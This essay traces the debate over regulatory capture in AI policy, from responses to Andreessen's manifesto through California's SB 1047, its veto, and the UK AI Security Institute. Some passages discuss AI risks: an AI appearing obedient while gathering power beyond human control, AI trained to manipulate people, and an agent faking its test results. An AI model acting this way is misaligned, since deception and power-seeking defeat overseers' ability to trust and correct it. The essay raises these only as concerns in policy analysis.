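Ngo saw three problems with techno-optimism even without advanced AI. Wars had become more destructive, technology let the powerful exploit others on a larger scale (he cited factory farming), and a reckless or malicious person could do more damage, for instance with an engineered virus. He thought optimists had partial answers to all three, and he would still have called himself a techno-optimist if these had been the main problems.

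Ngo disagreed with them about AI systems that make their own decisions. In his view, freedom has worked well because people who are free to choose tend to push the world toward what people value. If AI agents made many of the choices, they would push it toward what they valued instead, and nobody understands how an AI's motives develop. Ngo thought the most likely outcome was that such systems would be wise and kind. But they might instead appear to obey while steadily increasing their own power, and humanity would have no "reset button" if it lost control.

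This answers the manifesto better than another assertion that the danger is real, because it identifies an assumption Andreessen needed. The case for leaving decisions to many free individuals depends on who those individuals are. Someone can accept everything Andreessen wrote about markets and still doubt that it applies when those individuals are not human.

Ngo also objected that the manifesto drew on Nick Land, a philosopher who expects humans to lose control and welcomes the prospect. One reader wondered whether Andreessen had borrowed Land's ideas only to explain the economics, and pointed out that Andreessen also cited writers with a much more humane view of the future.

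Ngo was also wary of his own side's arguments. Multiplying a small risk by the value of humanity's entire future gives a number that outweighs everything else, and people had used similar calculations to justify totalitarianism and atrocities. He did not rule out such reasoning, but he wanted to be "extremely, extremely careful" with it.

Ngo's practical program was mostly research. Scientists would study the motives of artificial minds, and societies would experiment with prediction markets and better voting systems, so that people could eventually steer technology instead of using "blunt cudgels" on it. This program offered incumbents little to capture, but it also gave legislators little to enact. Ngo compared slower AI progress to braking before a sharp bend, but he didn't say who would control the slowdown, which is what the capture charge is about.

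### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, examined that question in more depth. Fortune described his essay, published on November 27, as a 10,000-word response to the manifesto. He was not an alignment researcher, but the people he thanked for feedback included Nate Soares of MIRI and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm. The podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, later said that, unusually, he had won praise both from people who wanted to speed up AI and from people who feared it.

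Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, agreed with Andreessen that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it by even a decade would do great harm, but disagreed that markets would choose the right technologies by themselves. He argued that the air in many cities was cleaner and the ozone layer was recovering because people had noticed these problems and acted together, in the case of ozone through an international treaty. One reader on LessWrong replied that humanity had years to fix all these problems after they appeared, but might not survive long enough to fix a superintelligent AI.

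Buterin feared both extinction and AI letting a few people rule everyone else. He argued that dictators have always needed officials to watch the population and soldiers to fight, all of whom can refuse, and that AI surveillance and robot armies would remove that limit. He had a similar concern about AI safety, and wrote that far too many plans to save the world involved "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. His example was OpenAI's board, which had dismissed Altman ten days earlier without giving detailed reasons. The dismissal failed when employees threatened to leave en masse.

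Buterin called his alternative "d/acc", short for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential acceleration. The "acc" came from effective accelerationism, a movement that wanted faster technological progress of every kind. He wanted people to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, especially those that work without a central authority. His examples included air filters and fast open-source vaccines against engineered diseases, more secure phones and browsers, and supplies that would last through a war. Effective altruists had long called the underlying idea differential technology development.

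This answered the capture charge better than Hinton's appeal to sincerity, because it holds whatever its author's motives are. Andreessen's bootleggers profit because a government office decides who may enter the market. People can build better air filters or fund open vaccines without such an office, and without any AI startup having to ask for permission.

Buterin also addressed worries about censorship, reasoning that the better people's tools are for recognizing scams and falsehoods, "the less we have to fight over censorship". He admired Community Notes, the system on X that attaches corrections to posts, which favors notes that users from across the political spectrum approve over the most popular ones. None of the replies to Andreessen's June essay had proposed an alternative to speech rules. However, such tools do little about a chatbot that explains how to make a virus, because everything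 it tells the user may be true.

Buterin cited polls he had run on three platforms as evidence that people had little trust in any single controller of AI. He asked whether people would rather see one group monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start, or everyone wait ten years. The group was a corporation, a government or a multinational body, depending on the poll. A majority preferred the delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. He concluded that people resisted licensing schemes because they did not want anyone to monopolize something so powerful, and that such schemes might lower the risk of extinction but lead to a permanent dictatorship.

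Two days later, Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, pointed out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that Buterin's followers tend to be people interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so they naturally opposed central control. The question also left out what most supporters of licensing wanted, which was several licensed companies rather than one.

Buterin wondered whether the public might prefer a more extreme-sounding policy that would ban the most advanced AI research and require everything else to be open-sourced. Incumbents would gain much less from this than from licensing, because nobody could sell the banned models and competitors could copy the permitted ones. But it would be far more restrictive than anything in Altman's proposal, and Andreessen would not have welcomed it.

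### The limits of decentralization

Andreessen's side usually answered the danger of one dominant AI by proposing that many competing developers keep each other in check. Buterin, though enthusiastic about decentralization, doubted that this balance would last. Ethereum had tried for years to keep any one program from running most of its network, and the leading program's share had fallen from above 70 percent to under 45 percent. But this had taken deliberate, coordinated effort, and many ordinary markets had turned into monopolies. An AI that could improve itself might also pull ahead of its rivals very quickly. Nielsen shared this doubt because information businesses are so often winner-take-all.

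Andreessen assumed that competition would survive if the government left it alone. Buterin and Nielsen thought the market could become concentrated without help from regulators. If they are right, defeating every licensing bill would not keep the market open, so safety researchers could reply that the choice was not simply between regulation and free competition.

Nielsen's main criticism was that Buterin had not explained who would pay for defense. Safety is often a public good, which benefits people whether or not they contribute to it. If cleaner air in a business district cost $10 million and saved each of 1,000 employers $50,000 in sick leave, together they would save $50 million. But no employer would spend $10 million to save $50,000, and each would have a reason to wait for the others. Nielsen noted that the makers of the Covid vaccines had captured almost none of the vaccines' value,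 and he thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much.

Subsidies could fill the gap, but an official would then have to decide which technologies are defensive, and companies would lobby to have their own products included. Nielsen expected the classification to be difficult. Many countries have described their nuclear weapons as defensive, and a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine, though that doesn't make the vaccine a weapon. Subsidies would therefore bring back some of the opportunity for capture that Buterin had removed from licensing.

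A commenter on LessWrong feared that AI might inherently favor attackers. Training an AI to manipulate people is fairly straightforward, because developers can measure whether the manipulation works, but training it to protect people from manipulation seems much harder. The commenter also expected AI to favor centralization, since many copies of one system could coordinate easily and take over more and more of the economy.

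Nielsen raised a deeper difficulty the day after he published his notes. Science might discover what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that almost anybody could make and use to destroy civilization. Buterin's program seemed very sensible to him if no such recipes exist, but if they do, the only defense may be not to discover them. Open research would then be dangerous in itself, and Hinton's remark about open-sourcing nuclear weapons would deserve a more serious response than LeCun gave it.

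Buterin (2025) later conceded in *d/acc* that the most compelling criticism of his essay had come from safety researchers. They told him that his program would be fine if strong AI were half a century away. But because strong AI might be only a few years away, they said, accelerating good technologies was not enough, and governments also had to slow down bad ones. Buterin admitted that he had offered no specific way to do this. His original reply had avoided the capture problem partly by leaving out the rules that cause it.

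He now preferred legal liability. It would start with the people who use an AI system and extend to the companies that offer or develop it, since many users could never pay for a catastrophe. He also suggested making equipment owners liable if an AI hacked their equipment and used it to cause a disaster, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. New industrial AI chips would run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would work for all such chips or for none, so officials could not let a favored company continue while stopping its competitors, a protection against capture that ordinary licenses lack. But any one of the three bodies could halt the industry by refusing to sign. And unless governments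 also dealt with older chips, the companies that owned the most of them could keep training while newcomers waited.

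## 2024: research on capture and the fight over California's SB 1047

Until 2024, people arguing about regulatory capture mostly had to guess what AI companies would do. That year California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risk, and the companies had to say whether they wanted it. If Andreessen was right, the leading developers should have welcomed the bill, and it would have hurt their small rivals. The governor vetoed it in September, so nobody saw its effect on those rivals, but its text shows whom it would have burdened, and the companies' letters show what they asked for.

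### What policy experts saw companies doing

Wei and colleagues studied industry influence just as the fight over the bill was beginning. In January and February 2024, Kevin Wei held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with people who knew AI policy. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at European and British policy organizations. Wei approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewees described what companies wanted, looked at a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy, and picked out the ones that mattered most for AI. These came up most often:

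| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university research |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details about how a model works |
| Status | 7 | Trading on the prestige of technology executives |
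| Media capture | 7 | Sponsoring articles and hosting events with news outlets |

Most interviewees feared that companies would use this influence to get weak rules or none at all. That would also be capture, but the kind Andreessen left out. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two doubted that it mattered yet. One thought AI developers had not sold enough to seek such protection. An economist said that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because the cost already keeps most newcomers out.

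The former congressional staffer came closer to Andreessen's view, suggesting that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new expenses while their competitors have to catch up. Such a rule could be too weak to protect the public and still be expensive for a newcomer.

Andreessen's own firm appears in the study as an example of industry influence. One interviewee cited its 2023 promise to fund political candidates who shared its views on technology, and said many elected officials took this to mean the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI.

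The study can't show how common any of this was, because the sample was small and not random, and the United States had no law on general-purpose AI for a company to shape in its favour. Wei and colleagues thank Anderljung and Casper, among others, for conversations and feedback, so a sceptic might suspect that the study reflects a safety researcher's view, although it deliberately recruited people of different ideologies. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against saying that they had. The warning applies both to Andreessen and to safety advocates who blame capture whenever a bill fails.

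Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, so that officials depend less on companies for information. They also want independent funding for academics, think tanks and auditors, stricter ethics rules for officials who leave for industry, more disclosure of lobbying, and a chance for outside groups to comment before a draft law takes shape. Most of their interviewees doubted that disclosure alone would do much. These measures would guard against both weak rules and strict ones that block newcomers, so they answer Andreessen better than a promise of good intentions does. But they address only companies' influence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that a central AI regulator would also hear from groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, the healthcare industry and media companies.

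### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) lists three sponsors, one of them the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The year before, the Center for AI Safety had suggested a cut-off low enough to catch Llama 2. SB 1047's was a thousand times higher and came with a minimum cost as well. The final text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, covered two kinds of model:

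- a new model trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, if the computing cost more than $100 million
- a model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, if that computing cost more than $10 million

From 2027 a state agency could change the FLOP thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation. The Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the computing power needed for the bill to cover a new model.

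The bill was about "critical harms". These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes an AI committed with little human oversight, and anything else of comparable severity. Developers of covered models had these main duties:

- Before training, they had to secure the model against theft and misuse, make sure they could shut it down, and publish a safety protocol that explained how they would test it.
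- Before release, they had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards. They could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained.
- From 2026 they had to hire an independent auditor every year. A senior officer also had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the state's attorney general.
- They had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and they could not punish employees who warned the state about a danger.

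The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model with a computing cost of $100 million, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million.

The bill's definition of critical harm did not cover offensive speech, bias or misinformation, so officials could not have used it to object to output that was merely offensive. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill would still have limited what a model could say, because a developer would have needed to stop its model from explaining how to build a biological weapon if the explanation was not already public.

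The bill's reasonable-care standard left more room for capture. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered how its safety protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. In 2024 those developers were the incumbents, so a newcomer that grew large enough to need a protocol might have had to match practices that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had designed for themselves, much as the former congressional staffer described. The bill might also have helped small developers through CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power, but only if lawmakers funded it.

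### How the bill changed

An early version of SB 1047, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed, covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP and any others that could reasonably be expected to perform as well. That definition would eventually have included small developers' models. The later $100 million minimum training cost protected small developers, but it also exempted dangerous models that cost less to train.

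The bill also exempted developers who could show, before training a model, that it would not have hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, and called this a "perpetual catch-22". In June the Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model would have to assess its risks.

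The same amendments required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The committee said the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime", but for developers the certificate might have worked much like a license. The final version replaced the certificate requirement with the annual audit, and developers did not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

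In a letter to Wiener dated August 2, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) raised a long list of objections, and the final bill dealt with several of them:

- Officers no longer had to certify a model's risks under penalty of perjury.
- Fine-tuning counted only if it cost more than $10 million. The firm had complained that the rule applied whatever the cost.
- Safety protocols and audit reports were exempt from public records requests, which the firm thought competitors would use to get at trade secrets.
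- The shutdown requirement applied only to models that the developer controlled.
- A proposed Frontier Model Division, whose discretion the firm had called "unchecked", disappeared.

Others had asked for some of these changes, so the letter may not have caused them. Still, the changes show that critics could improve a safety bill without defeating it. The Assembly passed the final version 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved it 30 to 9 the next day.

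### Who supported it and who opposed it

Wiener told Fortune (2024) that the fight between safety experts and venture capitalists was like the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*, and that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". The main participants gave these reasons:

- **Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig** strongly supported the bill. Lessig is a law professor who founded Creative Commons, which promotes the free sharing of creative work. In their *Letter to CA state leadership*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and stressed that it had no licensing regime and no strict liability. They particularly wanted its protections for whistleblowers.
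- **Anthropic** gave qualified support. In an August letter to the governor, Anthropic (2024) judged that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. It liked the requirement that companies publish safety protocols and be honest about them. It still worried about binding rules for auditors and about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred.
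- **OpenAI** opposed it. OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely but wanted federal rules instead of "a patchwork of state laws", because the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is a matter of national security. It also feared that companies and engineers would leave California.
- **Google and Meta** wrote to Wiener with concerns. According to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint, Meta thought the bill threatened to make California unfavorable for developing and deploying AI.
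- **Andreessen Horowitz** opposed it as a burden on startups and open models. The firm also argued that existing law already bans bioweapons and large cyberattacks, and that the bill violated the US Constitution by interfering with interstate commerce.
- **Y Combinator**, which funds and advises new startups, organized an open letter against the bill with a number of AI startups. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reports their claim that it could "undermine competition". Engine (2024), a nonprofit that represents startups in policy debates, also wrote in opposition.
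- **Zoe Lofgren**, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, opposed it too. OpenAI quoted her warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren described herself as someone who rarely comments on state bills.

Three of the four leading developers on this list opposed the bill or had concerns about it, and the fourth supported it only after getting many of the changes it wanted. One would not expect this from Andreessen's account. OpenAI's opposition is the most striking, since Altman had asked Congress for a stricter system only 15 months earlier. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's response that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". He was nearly right, since most of OpenAI's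 letter was about which government should regulate AI, though it did object to giving enforcement to state agencies. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers criticized the company's stance.

Anthropic fits Andreessen's prediction better, since it was an incumbent, already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required, and called the burden feasible "for companies like ours". But most of the changes it sought loosened the bill. It had argued against having the Frontier Model Division issue detailed guidance enforced by penalties before any harm occurred, saying that nobody yet knew the best safety practices. A company would have more reason to want a weaker regulator if it were trying to avoid supervision than if it were trying to keep rivals out, so Anthropic's lobbying is easier to reconcile with the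 kind of capture Wei's interviewees feared.

Anthropic also criticized its own side. It thought the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its proponents had underrated the danger of "burdensome or illogical rules" until very late. It also urged the government not to use the bill's provisions for unrelated goals, which was much the way Andreessen had expected rules about speech to expand.

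### Startups and open models

The bill's supporters argued that it would place little burden on most startups. In his *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz wrote that, apart from companies renting out very large computing clusters, the bill's effect on a company depended almost entirely on whether it spent $100 million training a model or $10 million fine-tuning one. He concluded that it was "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". The supporters' own explanation, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said the bill would impose few or no new duties on the vast majority of AI startups and on everyone who builds applications on other companies' models.

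Andreessen Horowitz replied that even early-stage startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training. It cited several startups, some of them its own investments, that had raised more than that. But a startup can raise $100 million without spending it all on computing for one model. A few well-funded startups might have spent that much on one, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledged when they wrote that such costs were out of reach for "all but the largest startups".

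The firm also misapplied the bill's compute thresholds in its letter. It counted at least three existing models above $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. But the $3 \times 10^{25}$ threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, while a new model had to exceed $10^{26}$. The firm then compared the bill to the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" slower than today's phones. That would be a fair objection to a threshold set only in FLOP, but SB 1047 also required a training run to cost more than $100 million, so a run that became cheap enough for an ordinary startup would no longer have been covered.

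The firm had a stronger argument about legal costs. It said large software companies have "armies of lawyers", while startups pay expensive outside firms, so compliance costs would increase concentration in the market. That is a disadvantage for any startup covered by the bill, but the bill covered very few. The letter claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would also be subject to the law, but the committee's June amendments had already restricted the developer's duties to whoever trained the model or fine-tuned it above the threshold.

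Each side accused the other of arguing unfairly. Wiener titled his July letter to the two investment firms *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), and Andreessen Horowitz objected to his calling them fearmongers. In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely called two of the firm's claims false, including one that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for the listed harms. The bill then required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean certainty. Lawmakers later lowered the standard to reasonable care.

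Critics also objected that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, because developers who had to be able to shut down every copy of a model could never release one openly. The Assembly committee had tried to settle this in June by limiting the requirement for modified copies to those the developer controlled. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the text still did not include this limit for the original model. It had a point about the wording, which the final bill corrected.

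That did not settle the matter for open models, because their developers also had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause a critical harm. Supporters replied that developers could still release a covered model if they tested it and reasonably judged it safe enough. In *Setting the Record Straight*, they told Democrats in Congress that protecting startups and open source was one of the bill's goals. But the safety standard might have been hard to meet. The Assembly committee noted that OpenAI's models begin to change their behavior after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, while a leaked document put GPT-4's training at 13 trillion. Fine-tuning could therefore begin to change a model using about one 65-millionth as much data as its original training. The original developer would have remained responsible for copies that others fine-tuned far more heavily than that,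 and the committee doubted whether anyone could guarantee their safety.

The investors' complaint is strongest for a startup that had no duties under SB 1047 but depended on a free model from Meta. Meta might have decided that releasing its next model was too risky, and the startup would then have had to rent a closed model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Those two would have gained customers from a law that OpenAI opposed and Anthropic did not design. Someone who thinks the open release of a dangerous model could kill many people may accept that outcome, but the bill's $100 million training-cost threshold would not have prevented it.

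### The veto

On September 29, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that "safety protocols must be adopted". He objected mainly that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost instead of their actual risks. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticized the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a risky setting.

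In rejecting the bill, Newsom cited the same threshold that its supporters had used to answer the charge of regulatory capture. Wiener and his allies had exempted models that were cheap to train so that startups would have nothing to fear, and Newsom replied that those models might be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues had foreseen this weakness in 2023. Newsom didn't mention regulatory capture, startups or open source. If California had followed his reasoning, it might have regulated more small developers.

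Newsom wrote that he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days, aimed at "specific, known risks". The risks he listed for that year's legislation included misinformation and deepfakes. California was regulating some AI-made content in the same month that Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which was confined to catastrophes, so lawmakers evidently did not need the alignment researchers' bill to regulate content.

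The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the governor had also recruited leaders in the field to advise the state. Senator Wiener complained in a statement from his office that companies building extremely powerful technology now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

Lovely later wrote that Newsom had given in to political and industry pressure. The pressure was real, but to show that the veto was regulatory capture, a critic would also have to show that it harmed the public and that industry influence caused it. Newsom gave his own reasons for the veto, and the bill's opponents included members of Congress as well as companies.

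### What executives said about extinction

In December 2024 Lovely tested a related accusation, that large technology companies promote fears of extinction because they profit from them. Ng had made a version of it in 2023. Lovely reasoned that if it was true, the heads of those companies should have been among the people warning most often and most forcefully of catastrophe. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, so Lovely collected their leaders' public statements.

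Most leaders of big technology companies had played down the danger from AI or ignored it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most tasks. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation but avoided a question about extinction. Elon Musk was the only current head of such a company to say explicitly that AI threatened humanity's existence.

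Sundar Pichai of Google had said in 2023 that people might lose control of AI, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. But Lovely gives so many examples of executives reassuring legislators that it is hard to believe the largest companies, as a group, were campaigning to frighten them.

The survey is less informative about the companies most often accused of seeking capture. LeCun had named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the heads of all three had warned that AI could cause human extinction. Their wealthier backers could also have benefited without saying anything alarming themselves. Microsoft, for example, had invested heavily in OpenAI, so a rule that protected OpenAI from competitors would have helped Microsoft even if Nadella sounded calm about AI.

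Lovely examined whether the warnings from these smaller companies had changed. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023 he was saying he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and in an essay published in September 2024 the only drawback he named was disruption to jobs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whom Lovely considered more worried than the others, had also begun to emphasize the benefits. Lovely thought that investors, lawyers and the fear of regulation had made the founders more cautious about what they said, though he acknowledged that their views might have changed.

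A commenter objected that this did not clear everyone. OpenAI began as an organization devoted to safety, the commenter pointed out, and Altman's conduct was "entirely consistent" with exaggerating the danger to attract money and support, then dropping the subject once it became inconvenient. Lovely largely agreed that this was possible, but guessed that Altman had believed his own warnings in 2015, partly because *Superintelligence*, an influential book on the subject, had appeared the year before.

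The public record fits both explanations, since a sincere founder under commercial pressure and a cynical one would have changed their message at about the same time. Either way, OpenAI talked less about extinction in 2024, while California's legislature was considering a bill to prevent catastrophes. That would have been an odd choice for a company that wanted fear of extinction to produce favorable rules.

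### Whether the companies wanted a friendlier bill

An investor could reply that a company may oppose one bill because it hopes for a better one. Altman had asked for a federal licensing agency, and a company that wants one national law has good reason to fight a state law first. A law could also have favored some incumbents over others, since Meta released open models and would have carried a burden that OpenAI and Anthropic avoided. Andreessen Horowitz claimed in its letter both that "nearly every major developer" objected to SB 1047 and that one of its rules would work "to the benefit of big tech". Both claims can be true if the rule would have hurt smaller competitors more.

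Companies that fight a law and lose can still capture the regulator by spending years influencing the officials who apply it. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that this is especially likely where technology changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources, all of which is true of AI. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to revise its audit rules every year, subject to approval by a nine-member board. The bill barred board members from having a financial interest in the companies they regulated, but it also reserved a seat for someone from the AI industry. If Newsom had signed it, the incumbents might have benefited from the agency more than they expected.

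OpenAI's letter supports only part of this answer. The company did want federal rules, and it named three bills in Congress that it had endorsed. One would have given legal backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another would have widened access to AI research resources, and the third would have funded AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have created a barrier for competitors. OpenAI also did not use the letter to ask for the licensing agency that Altman had described to the Senate, though it was a good opportunity to do so.

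Under the investors' answer, nothing a company does can count against the charge of capture, because support for a safety bill is evidence of capture and opposition only means that the company is holding out for a more useful bill. To avoid this problem, investors would have to say beforehand what the more useful bill would contain. For example, it might turn the incumbents' existing practices into legal duties and apply them to companies too small to have developed such practices. SB 1047 came close to doing the first, since courts could have compared a newcomer's protocol with those of the incumbents, but its $100 million threshold ruled out the second.

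## 2025 and 2026: the censorship charge becomes government policy

The charges that Andreessen had made as an investor became the position of the American government on February 11, 2025, when Vice President J. D. Vance repeated both at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety. Within six months, Britain and the United States had removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, and President Donald Trump had ordered federal agencies not to buy "woke" AI. Both governments kept testing whether models could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

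### Vance's speech in Paris

Vance told the summit he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents", and that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation very often already had a market advantage. He argued that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, governments should ask who would benefit.

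That is a sensible question, but Vance did not name an incumbent that had asked for regulation. Altman's 2023 request for licensing would have been a good example. SB 1047 would not, because most of the leading developers resisted it. Vance did cite the European Union's privacy regulation for its burden on small firms, which is not an AI safety law.

Vance feared that AI would fall under the control of "massive players" who wanted "to censor or control users' thoughts". This is closer to LeCun's worry about a few companies than to Andreessen's worry about governments and pressure groups. But Vance also attacked Europe's Digital Services Act for policing "so-called misinformation", and he ridiculed AI image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. Neither the act nor the images came from work on catastrophic risk, and Vance did not say they had, but he did not separate the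 subjects. His irritation with the image generators resembled what Christiano had warned about in 2022, that irritation with companies' inoffensive systems might turn people against alignment.

Near the end of his speech, Vance conceded that not all safety concerns "go out the window", and he had earlier promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse". Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI partly so that people would take his policy views more seriously, found both remarks encouraging in *Emergency blog post*. He thought Vance might accept light regulation that dealt only with extreme risks and that Big Tech did not control. He called security "the new safety" in some respects, because governments had neglected it for too long. He also thought it might last longer as a cause because it was less ideological.

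Brundage shared Vance's wariness of capture, but pointed out that others besides Big Tech were warning of serious risks. The heads of AI companies also had little to gain from such warnings under the Trump administration, but kept making them. That is a fair answer to the charge that people warn of catastrophe for gain, but it doesn't answer the capture argument.

Mowshowitz was much angrier. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, he wrote that Andreessen and his allies were "seemingly puppeting the administration". His evidence was that Vance had repeated their arguments. Sriram Krishnan, who had been a partner at Andreessen's firm in 2023, endorsed the speech. So did David Sacks, the official in charge of AI policy, who later accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. These links suggest that Andreessen and his allies had influence, but don't prove that they controlled the administration.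 Mowshowitz also replied that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had consistently opposed all the relevant regulations, even more strongly in private than in public. That claim leaves out Altman's Senate testimony, but the companies' recent conduct fits it better than it fits Vance's account.

Reactions to the summit's closing statement showed how much some safety researchers differed from the movement Andreessen had confused them with. Daniel Eth, whom Mowshowitz quoted, was proud of the United States and Britain for refusing to sign it. Eth complained that the statement ignored weapons of mass destruction and loss of control but included vague language about inclusivity. Someone using catastrophe as a pretext for speech rules would hardly have made that complaint. Mowshowitz also thought the statement was worse than nothing, but he blamed the American delegation for demanding that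 it leave out those same dangers. By his account, the Americans did not want the language about inclusivity either.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Three days after Vance spoke, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle said its work "won't change". The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, attack computer systems, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

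In a statement published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle added that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That was not quite right, because the institute's original remit was broader. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set it up in 2023, wanted it to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Kyle was now separating subjects that Sunak had put together, much as Hassabis did in autumn 2023.

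In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that his department was still dealing with bias through other programs, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Responding to the change, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, told the Independent that it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan for harms that the government had promised to tackle. He cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain.

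Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organization Full Fact objected that if the government stopped examining what data companies used to train their models, it might leave decisions about that data to "the most powerful internet platforms". LeCun had feared much the same, and the objection should also trouble people who fear censorship.

The Center for AI Policy, which in 2023 had wanted frontier models to be licensed, objected for a different reason. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) noted that some people now took "AI safety" to include emotional harm, a highly partisan subject, and the group did not mind if American officials copied the new name. Its objection was to an institute that looked only for harms with a clear perpetrator, because a system that malfunctions while running an electricity grid can do great damage without anyone misusing it. The group compared the new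 focus to ignoring the safety of an airplane and worrying only about the pilot.

This is the problem alignment researchers care about most. A team that studies criminal misuse would not look for an agent that fakes its test results, because no criminal is involved. The press release did not mention such failures, but in his letter ten days later, Kyle cited an international report led by Bengio and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that Britain could not afford to ignore them. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

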